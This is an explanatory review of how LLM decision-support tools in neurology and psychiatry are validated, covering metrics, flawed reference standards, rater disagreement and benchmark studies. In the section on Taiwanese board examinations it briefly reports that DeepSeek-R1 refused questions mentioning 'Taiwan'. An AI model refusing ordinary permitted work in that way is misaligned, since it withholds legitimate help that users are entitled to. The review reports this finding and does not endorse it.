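# Clinical validation of large language model decision-support tools in neurology and psychiatry

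## What these tools do and what validation has to show

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions and writes in ordinary language. Some clinicians now use LLMs as decision-support tools, which give them patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis or treatment but leave the decision to them. Clinical validation tests whether that advice is accurate and whether anyone benefits from it. Neurology treats disorders of the brain, spinal cord, nerves and muscles, and psychiatry treats mental disorders. Both depend heavily on what patients say and what clinicians observe. Much of this information is already text, so both fields are obvious places to try an LLM.

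A 26-year-old man, for example, comes to a clinic after a possible first seizure. He collapsed at work, jerked for about a minute and remembers nothing, so a colleague who saw it comes with him. The neurologist types in the history, the colleague's account, the examination and the blood results. The tool returns a ranked list of explanations: an epileptic seizure, a faint with some jerking, or a functional seizure (an attack that resembles an epileptic one without the abnormal electrical activity in the brain). It may also suggest an EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, and an MRI scan. The neurologist decides what the attack was, whether to treat it and what to tell the man about driving. If nobody asked whether he felt light-headed and turned grey before he fell, the tool lacks a good clue to a faint. Wunsch and Hier (2026) note in *Large language models for neurology* that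 a model can reason only over what someone has recorded.

For a 45-year-old woman whose depression has not lifted after two antidepressants, the tool receives the drugs, doses and dates, her questionnaire scores, her other illnesses and the psychiatrist's notes. It might return a forecast or a set of options (switch drug, add a second one such as lithium, start psychotherapy, consider electroconvulsive therapy) with reasons for each. *Prediction of 12-Week Remission in Patients With Depressive Disorder* tests LLMs that forecast whether a patient will recover on a given antidepressant within twelve weeks. The psychiatrist and the patient choose the treatment. Such tools often take the diagnosis as given. *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, for example, describes a planned antidepressant adviser for patients whom a clinician or another AI system has already diagnosed.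 If the woman actually has bipolar disorder, or stopped taking the second drug after a week, a sensible ranking of antidepressants does not address her actual problem.

### What sits behind the answer

Tools that look the same to a clinician can work quite differently. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini works from its training and from whatever the clinician types. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software also searches a chosen collection, such as treatment guidelines, and gives the model relevant passages to use in its answer. OpenEvidence, a platform for clinicians, works this way, according to *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026). A doctor types a question in plain language and gets back a short synthesis with references, according to *Promise or Precaution*. The doctor can check the answer against these references,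 but it may still be wrong, because the search can miss the passage that matters or find a good guideline that does not fit the patient.

A tool built into the health record collects the notes, drug list and test results itself, so the clinician doesn't have to retype them or choose what to mention. It can also make errors that a chatbot cannot. Gorenshtein, Shihada and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, cite an experiment in which LLM agents (models that can act in other software) coded visits accurately but then filed them under the wrong patient. These types of tool overlap in practice, because a tool inside the record can also search guidelines.

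The tools also do different jobs. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review, separates tools that extract or summarize information from tools that directly recommend something. Summarizing tools may be safer, but a summary of the woman's notes that leaves out a manic episode from ten years ago will influence the prescription as surely as a recommendation would.

Validation therefore starts from a tool's intended use, which is the stated task, user, patient group and setting it is offered for. A study can confirm or refute the claim that a tool "helps neurologists in a first-seizure clinic tell epileptic seizures from faints in adults, using the referral letter and the clinic note", but "helps with seizures" is too loose to test. If a chatbot scores well on typed cases, a hospital still learns rather little about how the same model would perform when fed automatically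 from the hospital's own records.

### Four questions, in order

Researchers test whether a tool's output is accurate for the intended use by comparing its answers with a reference standard, which is the answer a study treats as correct. For the man who collapsed, that might be the diagnosis two specialists agree on after a year of follow-up.

A tool that is accurate in one hospital may not be accurate in another, because hospitals differ in their patients and in how their doctors write. It therefore needs external validation, a test on patients from places that played no part in its development. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) pooled four sets of results on depression, anxiety, trauma and suicide risk, and found that GPT-4 identified 83% of the people it should have. The prediction interval, the range in which a result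 from a new setting would probably fall, ran from 2% to 100%, so the average gives a clinic almost no idea what to expect. Accuracy can also change over time because companies update commercial models without notice, as *Evaluation Frameworks for Predictive and Generative Oncology AI* (Yost, Callas and colleagues, 2026) points out.

To find out whether clinicians make better decisions with a tool than without it, researchers have to compare clinicians who have the tool with clinicians who do not. Measuring the tool's accuracy is not enough, because a neurologist may ignore good advice or show automation bias, the tendency to follow bad advice against the evidence in front of them.

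Validation has to show whether the patient fares better. For the man, this could mean fewer injuries from further seizures, or avoiding years on a drug he never needed; for the woman, it could mean recovery. Better decisions should improve outcomes, but the gain may be too small to matter, or the clinic may be unable to provide the treatment the tool suggests. Angus (2025), reporting from a *JAMA* summit on AI, argued that AI's chance of improving health for everyone depends heavily on learning quickly and reliably how these tools affect health.

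It makes sense to test a tool's accuracy on old records before running a trial, even though there is some merit to the view that only patient recovery counts. A trial is slow and exposes patients to the tool's mistakes, so it is better to catch an inaccurate tool beforehand. When a trial finds no benefit, the earlier results also help to show whether the advice was wrong or clinicians disregarded it.

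The published checklists for medical AI are divided in a similar way. Yost and colleagues, writing about cancer, sort them by purpose and warn against substituting one for another. TRIPOD-LLM covers what a study of an LLM should report, PROBAST+AI covers bias in studies of prediction models, and DECIDE-AI applies only once clinicians use a tool in their work. A study can be fully reported and still be biased, and even a sound study can describe a useless tool.

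### When the data came, and who saw the answer

A retrospective study uses data that already existed when researchers planned it, while a prospective study collects its data after planning. These terms describe only the timing of data collection, not whether the tool can influence care. In an offline test, nobody treating the patient sees the tool's answer, whereas in live use the treating clinician sees it and can act on it.

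Suppose a hospital runs every new seizure note through a model for six months, stores the answers unseen, and later compares them with the final diagnoses. This study is prospective but offline. It would provide better evidence than a test on old notes, because nobody could pick the cases with hindsight, but it would not show how neurologists react to the advice. A study can also be retrospective and cover live use, as when researchers review the records of a clinic that was already using a tool.

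The word "prospective" in an abstract needs checking, because Leung and colleagues apply it to any study with real-time data collection or live interaction with an LLM, including research interviews under controlled conditions. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, a prospective study at one centre, physicians put clinical dilemmas to three models and rated the replies. Their ratings are useful, but they are opinions about the answers and don't measure what happened to patients.

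### The scores

Validation studies often report five measures. As an example, suppose 100 adults attend a clinic after a suspected first seizure, and 40 of them turn out to have epilepsy.

- Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. If the tool flags 36 of the 40, its sensitivity is 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. If the tool clears 48 of the other 60, its specificity is 80%.
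- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The tool flagged 36 people correctly and 12 wrongly, so the value is 36 out of 48, or 75%.
- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the tool gives ten patients a 70% chance of epilepsy each, about seven of them should have it.
- Kappa is agreement between raters beyond chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two neurologists who each diagnose epilepsy in half the cases, at random, would agree on about 50 of the 100. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

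Positive predictive value is the measure that transfers least well between settings. In general practices where 40 of every 1,000 people with a blackout have epilepsy, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 36 people correctly and 192 wrongly. Its positive predictive value would fall from 75% to 16%.

High sensitivity can also make a tool look accurate when it flags nearly everyone. Gorenshtein and colleagues cite an epilepsy study in which GPT-4 had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 26.7%, so it missed nobody with epilepsy but wrongly flagged almost three-quarters of the people without it. Kappa is hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison, because the task may be hard for experts too. Wunsch and Hier report that three experienced neurologists had an average kappa of only 0.42 when they judged seizures from patients' written descriptions,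 while GPT-4, given no worked examples, reached 0.15.

### What researchers have tested so far

The best available overviews of this research are two reviews from 2026. Gorenshtein and colleagues searched for neurology studies up to February 2026, and Leung and colleagues searched for mental health studies up to March 2026.

| | Neurology (Gorenshtein and colleagues) | Mental health (Leung and colleagues) |
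|---|---|---|
| Studies | 36 | 66 |
| Simulations or vignettes (short written cases) | 13 | 37 |
| Retrospective | 17 | 22 |
| Prospective | 6 | 7 |
| Rating | High risk of bias in all 36 | Certainty low for five of six types of task, moderate for documentation and monitoring |

Most of this work bears on the first question, accuracy. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that 94% of the neurology studies lacked external validation, so there is very little evidence on the second. The evidence in the prospective rows is also weaker than it looks. One of the six neurology studies scored chatbots' answers to 30 questions about migraine. In mental health, the 14 studies of clinical decision support were 13 vignette studies and one simulated training exercise, so that review contains no decision-support study from live care.

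Gorenshtein and colleagues rated all 36 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias. They used an adapted version of QUADAS-AI, a checklist that covers how researchers selected patients or data, ran the AI and set the reference standard, as well as the study's flow and timing. Every study failed on selection. The warning signs included data from a single centre, fewer than 100 cases, and invented cases or exam questions in place of real patients. Most studies also left out calibration and any measure of clinical usefulness. The reviewers generally had fewer concerns about how researchers ran the models and set the reference standards, although some studies used public test cases that the model may have been trained on.

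This criticism is fair to the field as a whole but a poor guide to individual studies. Sample sizes ranged from 5 to 56,970, and a rating that every study receives cannot separate careful studies from careless ones. The review also counts no prospective stroke studies in its text but labels one as prospective in its table, and the caption to its flow diagram describes a different review with 21 studies. These inconsistencies probably don't change the broad picture, but they make the exact split between study designs less certain than it appears.

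The mental health studies received much better quality ratings than the neurology studies, largely because they were judged with a different instrument. Leung and colleagues rated their quality "generally acceptable", and 29 of the 48 studies in the largest design group met at least four of five criteria. The reviewers used the Mixed Methods Appraisal Tool, which sets criteria for each type of study, so a vignette study can score well without involving patients. They took the difference between vignettes and patients into account later, when they graded their confidence in the whole body of evidence, and most of those grades fell to low.

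The mental health map also has a gap, because Leung and colleagues set out to cover general-purpose models and exclude those with special retrieval tools. Their counts are therefore a weak guide to products that search guidelines. However, wider searches have not found many more clinical trials. In *Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, McLeod, Cong and colleagues (2026) found 120 studies up to June 2025, most of them exploratory, with limited evaluation in routine practice. For epilepsy, Ge, Sun and Wang (2026) searched up to May 2026 in *Modern generative large language models in epilepsy care* and called the evidence fragmented.

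### How many physicians already use AI

The usually quoted figure for physicians' AI use, 81%, comes from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) defines it as the share reporting "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice, which combines the 72% who use at least one of 17 listed applications with another 9% who are unsure which ones their practice offers. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents the whole 81% as physicians who use AI and compares it with 38% in 2023. On a like-for-like basis, use rose from 38% to 72%, which is still close to double.

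Much of that use, including billing codes, visit notes and translation, does not involve choosing a diagnosis or a drug. The most common application is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Assistive diagnosis is at 17%. These figures cover physicians of all specialties, 88% of whom called validation of safety and efficacy important to adopting a tool.

Data from OpenEvidence come closer to decision support. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarizes a *JAMA* paper of October 2026 on about 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. Three of the paper's authors work for the company, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), and the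 paper measured use, not whether the answers were right. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions were outside the clinician's own field, where a wrong answer is presumably harder to spot. Doctors often bypass their IT departments to use the tool, according to Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026), so their hospital may not have vetted it.

Physicians' questions are also a poor match for what researchers have tested. A third of their questions to OpenEvidence concerned treatment and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The French blog post *OpenEvidence* (2026) notes the mismatch with published evaluations, and the two reviews support this. Gorenshtein and colleagues list 14 neurology studies of diagnostic classification and 5 of clinical decision support, and Leung and colleagues list 29 of screening and diagnosis and 14 of decision support.

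## Why the correct diagnosis is hard to fix in psychiatry and neurology

A diagnostic tool's accuracy figure measures how often the tool agrees with the reference standard, so mistakes in the standard affect the figure. This hardly matters in parts of neurology. When someone suddenly loses the use of an arm, a CT scan shows within minutes whether the brain is bleeding, and an MRI scan shows most strokes caused by a blocked artery, although it can miss small ones in the first hours. These scans give a clear standard for judging whether a tool was right to suggest a stroke.

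Migraine and depression have no definitive test, so clinicians compare the patient's account with written criteria. Epilepsy is nearly as hard to confirm at a first visit, because a person with epilepsy can have a normal EEG. In *How confident are we of the diagnosis of epilepsy?*, van Donselaar, Stroink and Arts (2006) also advise against a diagnosis based mainly on the EEG when the history does not suggest seizures. The misdiagnosis rates in their review range from 5%, where a panel of three experienced child neurologists made the diagnosis, to at least 23% in a British population study.

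### Where the answer key comes from

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the diagnosis already in the record, usually the one made at discharge, as in a Chinese study of hospital records. Often a single doctor made that diagnosis in a hurry and did not record how unsure they were. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*, pooled 13 papers that compared ordinary clinical diagnoses of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder with diagnoses from standardized interviews. The average kappa was 0.41, and individual results ranged from 0.12 to 0.66. If the tool also reads the notes in which the doctor argued for the diagnosis, it can score well by repeating the doctor's conclusion. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of dental AI, uses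 the term "reference independence" for the property that such a test lacks.

Psychiatric research usually treats the structured interview, in which the interviewer asks set questions and applies fixed criteria, as the gold standard. But it still relies on what patients report, and they may have forgotten last year's episode or may not regard a past manic episode as illness. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, a meta-analysis of 57 studies, found only moderate agreement when patients had such an interview twice.

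An expert panel reduces the effect of one member's mistakes, but not of mistakes that all its members share. Panels can also set the reference answer for questions that don't ask for a diagnosis, as in a study of bipolar disorder that scored models against experts' rankings. A panel's answer is a less reliable standard when other experts would have answered differently. Raballo, Ravenda and Mira (2025), in *Diagnosing schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, gave nine LLMs two written cases for which only 33% of leading international psychiatrists had reached the designated diagnosis both times. The six commercial or large open models reached it in both cases. They may diagnose better than most of those psychiatrists, but when so many experts disagree with the answer key, the result depends heavily on who wrote it, and two cases are very few.

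Researchers can also wait to see how the illness develops. If the man has two more attacks and an EEG records one of them, the diagnosis is fairly safe. If he takes an anti-seizure drug and has no more attacks, either the drug worked or he never had epilepsy, and researchers cannot tell which from the follow-up.

Even a biological test usually needs someone to interpret it. *Interrater reliability of interictal EEG waveforms in Lennox–Gastaut Syndrome* cites a study in which experts judged 13,262 possible epileptic discharges on EEG, and the agreement between them had a kappa of 0.487. A test can also detect something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an old stroke on a scan that is unrelated to the current symptoms.

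### How far clinicians agree

About fifty years ago, the US–UK diagnostic project found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British psychiatrists, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. According to *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, results like this led psychiatrists to adopt explicit diagnostic criteria, beginning with the third edition of the DSM, the American diagnostic manual.

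The best-known test of the current criteria is *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). At 11 academic centres, two clinicians separately interviewed each patient in their usual way, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The table gives results for six adult diagnoses.

| Diagnosis | Pooled kappa | Range between sites |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (roughly, dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75–0.80 |
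| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27–0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39–0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13–0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a kappa of 0.28 does not mean that clinicians agreed on 28% of patients. At the Houston site, about 36% of patients had major depression and kappa was 0.25. Those figures imply that two clinicians agreed on about 65% of patients, compared with 54% expected by chance. They also imply that only about a third of the patients diagnosed with depression by at least one clinician got that diagnosis from both.

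The trial's investigators suggest that kappa for depression was low because some patients had several conditions at once. One clinician may diagnose a veteran with PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. Kappa is then high for PTSD and low for the other diagnoses. New wording does not explain the low figure, because the criteria for depression had not changed from the previous edition.

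Other studies have found higher agreement. *Inter-rater reliability of psychiatric diagnosis* (Di Forti, Liccione and Scarpazza, 2025) pooled 93 studies and found kappas between 0.60 and 0.73 for most groups of disorders, with very large differences between studies. Study design probably explains part of the gap. Earlier DSM trials often had two clinicians watch the same recorded interview, so both heard the same answers, and the trials selected patients with clearer conditions. The field trials are closer to the conditions in which a tool would be used in a clinic.

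Neurologists do not agree much better when no test can settle the diagnosis. In *Interrater agreement of the diagnosis and classification of a first seizure* (Stroink, 2004), six experienced child neurologists read descriptions of 100 children's first attacks. Their average kappa on whether the attack was a seizure was 0.41. Written criteria raised it only to 0.45. The neurologists then discussed the cases in two panels of three, and kappa between the panels was 0.60.

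All six neurologists read the same descriptions, so differences between accounts could not cause disagreement as they can in a clinic. Saleem, Arencibia and colleagues (2019), in *Investigation of patient and observer agreement on description of seizures*, compared accounts from 220 patients and observers. Patients and observers agreed very well on memory loss and on whole-body stiffening and shaking, but patients under-reported features that are easier for an observer to see.

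### What a flawed answer key does to a score

Suppose two psychiatrists see the same patients, half of whom have depression. Each psychiatrist correctly classifies 80% of the patients with depression and 80% of those without it, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree on 68% of patients, because both are right for 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong for 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Since they would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (68 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.36. That is above the field trials' figure for depression, so the assumed 80% accuracy is, if anything, too high.

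A tool that is never wrong would score 80% against A's diagnoses, because it would disagree with A every time A is mistaken. A tool that is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to A's, would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%.

A tool that has learned A's habits scores far better when it is judged against A's diagnoses. Perhaps A tends to diagnose depression in anyone who sleeps badly, and the tool picked this up from thousands of A's notes. Suppose it gives A's answer for 95% of patients and the opposite answer for a random 5%. If A is right for 80% of patients, the tool is right for 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 of them, or 77%.

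| Tool | Truly right | Score against A | Score against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Right 90% of the time, unrelated mistakes | 90% | 74% | 74% |
| Copies A | 77% | 95% | 66% |

The worst tool scores best against clinician A's diagnoses because it copies A's habit of diagnosing depression from poor sleep. Comparing the tool's answers with clinician B's diagnoses reveals the problem, but only because B doesn't share that habit. If B had trained in A's department and had the same habit, the tool could score very well against both.

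In *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019) simulated 200 patients and found that a random error rate of just 5% in the reference standard lowered a test's measured sensitivity from 97% to 93% and its specificity from 85% to 79%. They consider it rare for a test's measured performance to be inflated because it makes the same errors as the reference standard, but this may be less rare for models that learned from clinicians' own writing.

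The distortion from an imperfect reference standard also depends on how common the condition is, as Foody (2023) demonstrates in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*. Suppose 100 of 2,000 people are ill, and the reference standard correctly labels 95% of the ill and 95% of the healthy. It labels 95 of the ill people as ill, along with 95 of the 1,900 healthy people. A perfect tool flags only the 95 of those 190 who are really ill, so its sensitivity appears to be 50%. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives formulas that correct such errors when the reference standard's own sensitivity and specificity are known. For depression nobody knows them, because there is no better standard to compare it with.

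Some real models do copy the clinicians who labelled their training data. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) had 11 intensive-care consultants grade how ill the patient was in the same 60 cases, then trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. On patients from another database, the models agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.255. These were small conventional models trained on few cases, so some of the disagreement may be noise. An LLM learns from a huge number of writers and is unlikely to copy one psychiatrist unless a hospital tunes it on that psychiatrist's notes. It could still pick up habits that most psychiatrists share, which a panel of psychiatrists would not notice.

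### One interview, 880 raters

Even without knowing the right diagnosis, researchers can measure how much a rating changes when different software rates the same interview. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, used transcripts of 189 adults talking to an animated interviewer controlled by a human operator. Before the interview, participants filled in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire that covers eight symptoms of depression and gives a total score from 0 to 24. Of the participants, 30% scored 10 or more, the usual cut-off for further assessment.

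Lin combined 11 openly available models with five instructions (such as to rate as an experienced psychiatrist or to answer as the patient would), two versions of the transcript, and several ways of giving answers and turning them into a score. Each of the 880 resulting combinations, or "raters", rated every interview.

The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in summed symptom scores, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%. Even counting every component of the variation that involves participants raises their share to only 31%.

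Of these 880 raters, 540 would have passed an ordinary accuracy test, with an area under the curve (AUC) of at least 0.70. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a rater scores a randomly chosen person with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet two raters drawn at random from those 540 gave opposite screening decisions for 40% of participants. Half of all 880 raters screened one participant as positive whose PHQ-8 score was 5, which is mild.

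AUC measures how well a rater ranks people, regardless of where the cut-off falls. In typical set-ups, the models Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But per 100 people, 30 of whom were above the PHQ-8 cut-off, Qwen flagged 24 and missed 14 of the 30, while Mistral flagged 80 and missed one. Trivial choices also moved the cut-off. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points.

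Some of the disagreement between raters is easy to fix. Lin used the questionnaires of 40 participants to reset each rater's cut-off, which raised average accuracy on the remaining participants from 61% to 75% and halved disagreement to 20%. The rest is harder to fix because the raters rank people differently. When Lin had each rater pick the same number of people, two reasonably accurate raters still differed on 18% of participants. In a clinic with a fixed number of appointments, changing the rater would replace about 30% of the patients selected.

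The main results held in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory, where disagreement was again 40%. A hospital should still expect somewhat better results from a good current tool, because the models had at most 21 billion parameters and Lin took their answers without a reasoning step first. Larger models ranked people better, but their cut-offs were no better placed. Some of the 880 raters also reflected choices that few clinics would make, and disagreement fell to 31% among 44 raters with sensible instructions and scoring.

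No clinicians rated the transcripts, so a direct comparison is impossible. The Houston figures imply that two clinicians disagreed about depression in roughly 35% of patients. That is a similar rate, but those clinicians interviewed patients separately, which gave them more reasons to disagree.

It is also unclear what the ratings measured. The PHQ-8 is a patient's own report, not a diagnosis, and only 4% of raters gave ratings that tracked it significantly more closely than they tracked PTSD symptoms. The two questionnaires were so strongly correlated in this group (0.84) that the data could hardly separate them. A developer could not have identified the inaccurate raters by checking their consistency either. Most raters were consistent across the eight symptoms, and consistency was unrelated to accuracy across raters.

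### Ten models and 108 clinicians

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) compared ten LLMs with 108 German clinicians, mostly early in their careers. The study used three filmed interviews in which the same trained actor portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia. For each interview they rated, the clinicians and LLMs marked 100 signs and symptoms as absent, present or not assessable. Most clinicians rated only one interview. Three senior psychiatrists who train others in the rating system set the reference standard by unanimous agreement, spending about three hours on each video.

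The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched the panel on 72% of items. Clinicians averaged 68%, and GPT-5.1 scored at the 64th percentile of clinicians. It scored 81% on depression (clinicians 79%), 76% on mania (clinicians 68%) and 60% on schizophrenia (clinicians 58%), but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The weakest model matched the panel on 49% of items under the same conditions. Lenz and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of many models and settings on the same three interviews overstates the best model's performance.

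The clinicians watched videos of the interviews, but the models read transcripts, which may not show signs such as restlessness or a blank expression. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 17 of 27 ratings that depend on watching the patient. That answer is defensible from a transcript, but it often counted as an error because the clinicians had seen the videos. In the schizophrenia interview, the model got none of the nine ratings of this kind right, and without them its score would have been 66%.

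Clinicians and GPT-5.1 also made different kinds of errors on the items both could judge. Clinicians tended to give a definite rating even when the interview provided too little information. Their most common rating was wrong on 69 of the 300 items, and the panel had marked 44 of those "not assessable". GPT-5.1 was more reluctant to give a definite rating. The largest group of its errors, 28 of 84, were symptoms it rated "not assessable" but the panel had marked absent.

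A model and a clinician might catch each other's mistakes. In a simulation, Lenz and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to settle items on which two clinicians disagreed. For depression, the model was right on 69% of these items, compared with 63% for a board-certified colleague and 42% for a random choice between the two clinicians. For schizophrenia, the board-certified colleague did better than the model, 59% to 52%. No clinician saw the model's ratings, and three simulated interviews provide very little evidence about patients in general.

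In the same data, GPT-5.1 did better than the average clinician but worse than the clinicians as a group. Their most common answer was right on 231 of 300 items (77%), compared with 72% for the model.

### What a study can do about it

Pooling raters' judgements is also the simplest way to improve a reference standard. If three psychiatrists are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right in about 90% of cases. A perfect tool would then score about 90% against the vote, instead of 80% against a single psychiatrist. Real gains are smaller because a confusing patient tends to mislead all the raters. Raters also need to record their views before discussing them, since McHugh and colleagues warn that clinicians who can see earlier diagnoses may drift towards them. *Moving the field forward*, a review of EEG software, reports that the US Food and Drug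 Administration requires three expert readers to mark up the recordings, but researchers combine their readers' verdicts in at least four ways.

Sylolypavan and colleagues found that, in most cases, majority votes produced worse models than they could get by first excluding consultants whose grades a model could not learn. Excluding them makes some sense for training a model, but it seems risky for setting a reference standard, because a model can easily learn the grades of a consultant with a simple bad habit.

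It is better to keep patients whose diagnosis is disputed, and to report them separately along with how often the clinicians agreed with one another, than to keep only the patients on whom everyone agrees. In a sepsis study that McHugh and colleagues reanalysed, three outside experts and the patients' own doctors all agreed on 290 of 447 patients. A tool scored on only those 290 would be tested mainly on clear cases, whereas a neurologist wants help with the unclear ones. If three of five neurologists call an attack epileptic, a tool that puts the chance at 60% has not made an error. Reporting disagreement takes almost no extra work once a study has several raters. Lin also asks for reports of how often reasonable versions of a tool contradict each other.

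Following patients over time provides information that no panel had at the initial assessment. In an earlier report from the Dutch childhood epilepsy study, Stroink, Brouwer and colleagues followed 51 children who were left untreated after a single attack that had been hard to classify. Five later had epileptic seizures. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial, notes that the field trials did not test whether diagnosis becomes more reliable when the same clinician sees the patient over time. Psychiatry has a method in which experts diagnose patients using all the data from a period of follow-up, but Rocha Neto and colleagues found few results when they searched for it. Follow-up is also slow, and the developer may have replaced the model before the diagnosis is clear.

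Researchers can also measure whether patients recover, rather than whether the diagnosis is correct. Recovery matters more to a patient with persistent depression than whether two psychiatrists would agree on her diagnosis. But many people with depression improve anyway, so these studies need a comparison group, and they often measure recovery with another questionnaire.

For a first-seizure tool, the best available standard is probably a panel diagnosis after a year or two of follow-up, which an ordinary clinic can manage. For depression, follow-up can correct some diagnoses, such as a missed bipolar disorder, but it will not provide a decisive test. Studies of depression tools should use several independent raters and report their disagreement alongside the tool's score. If a tool agrees with psychiatrists about as often as they agree with each other, it has done as well as their diagnoses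 can measure, and only patients' outcomes can distinguish it from a better tool.

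## Tests on written cases and examination questions

Vignettes and simulations are the most common design in the mental health research that Leung and colleagues reviewed. A vignette about the woman with persistent depression would give her age, symptoms, past medications and other illnesses in a paragraph or two, and end with a question about the best next treatment. The researchers decide on the correct answer beforehand, give every model the same text, and often also give it to some clinicians.

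The design is popular because it is cheap and a wrong answer harms nobody. It needs no patients, consent forms or hospital records. Researchers can include disorders that a clinic sees once in several years, and every model or clinician tested gets the same account of the patient.

### Building and scoring a case

Researchers take cases from textbooks, journals and licensing exams, or have a program assemble them from hospital statistics. The answer key may be the diagnosis the case's author had in mind, or a ranking by specialists. Researchers usually enter each case in a new chat session so one case cannot influence the next.

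Whether a model outperforms clinicians can depend on the scoring rule. In *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders*, Wang and Jiang (2026) took 35 case questions from American licensing exams and collected ten possible diagnoses for each from ChatGPT-4o, three mental health professionals and their own tool, CapyEngine. ChatGPT-4o did best when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the ten counted. When only the top diagnosis counted, its accuracy fell by 69 percentage points and the clinicians' by 26, which left the clinicians slightly ahead of ChatGPT-4o. Part of ChatGPT-4o's fall may be due to the wording of the prompt, "top ten potential diagnoses", which didn't specify that the most likely should come first. A list of ten can still remind a clinician of a diagnosis they had forgotten, but the clinician still has to do most of the diagnosing.

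### Examination questions

Board examinations are easier to score because the right answer is one of a few printed options. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on the Taiwan Neurology Board Examinations (2018–2024)* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,715 past questions in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% correctly. DeepSeek-R1 lost up to 3.8% of a year's marks because it refused questions that contained words such as "Taiwan".

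*Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* (Almomani, Valaparla and colleagues, 2026) used 107 questions that neurologists wrote for the study. ChatGPT-5 scored 84.1%, and 16 neurology residents averaged 64.9%. The model also gave a confidence rating from 1 to 5 with each answer, but the ratings did not usefully indicate whether the answer was right. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports that four models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's general medical licensing exam, which is so high that the exam can hardly distinguish between good models.

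### Choosing a drug for bipolar depression

Treatment questions rarely have one right answer, so researchers have to use specialists' judgment as the standard. For *Clinical decision support for bipolar depression using large language models*, Perlis, Goldberg and colleagues (2024) generated 50 cases of bipolar depression using treatment patterns from hospital records. Three specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience, ranked the five best and five worst drugs to try next in each case. The drug with the best average rank was the "optimal" choice, and a drug counted as poor if any of the three listed it among the worst.

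GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023, listed its own five best choices both with and without an excerpt from the US Veterans Administration's 2023 guideline in the prompt. Including the excerpt amounts to RAG without the search step. Twenty-seven clinicians who treat bipolar disorder, mostly psychiatrists and psychiatric nurse practitioners, also took part, but only four of them answered a typical case.

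| | Model with guideline | Model alone | Community clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal drug ranked first | 50.8% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| Optimal drug in top three | 84.4% | 72.4% | 49.0% |
| Optimal drug in top five | 94.9% | 90.6% | 58.4% |
| At least one poor drug in the five | 12.0% | 10.8% | 22.0% |

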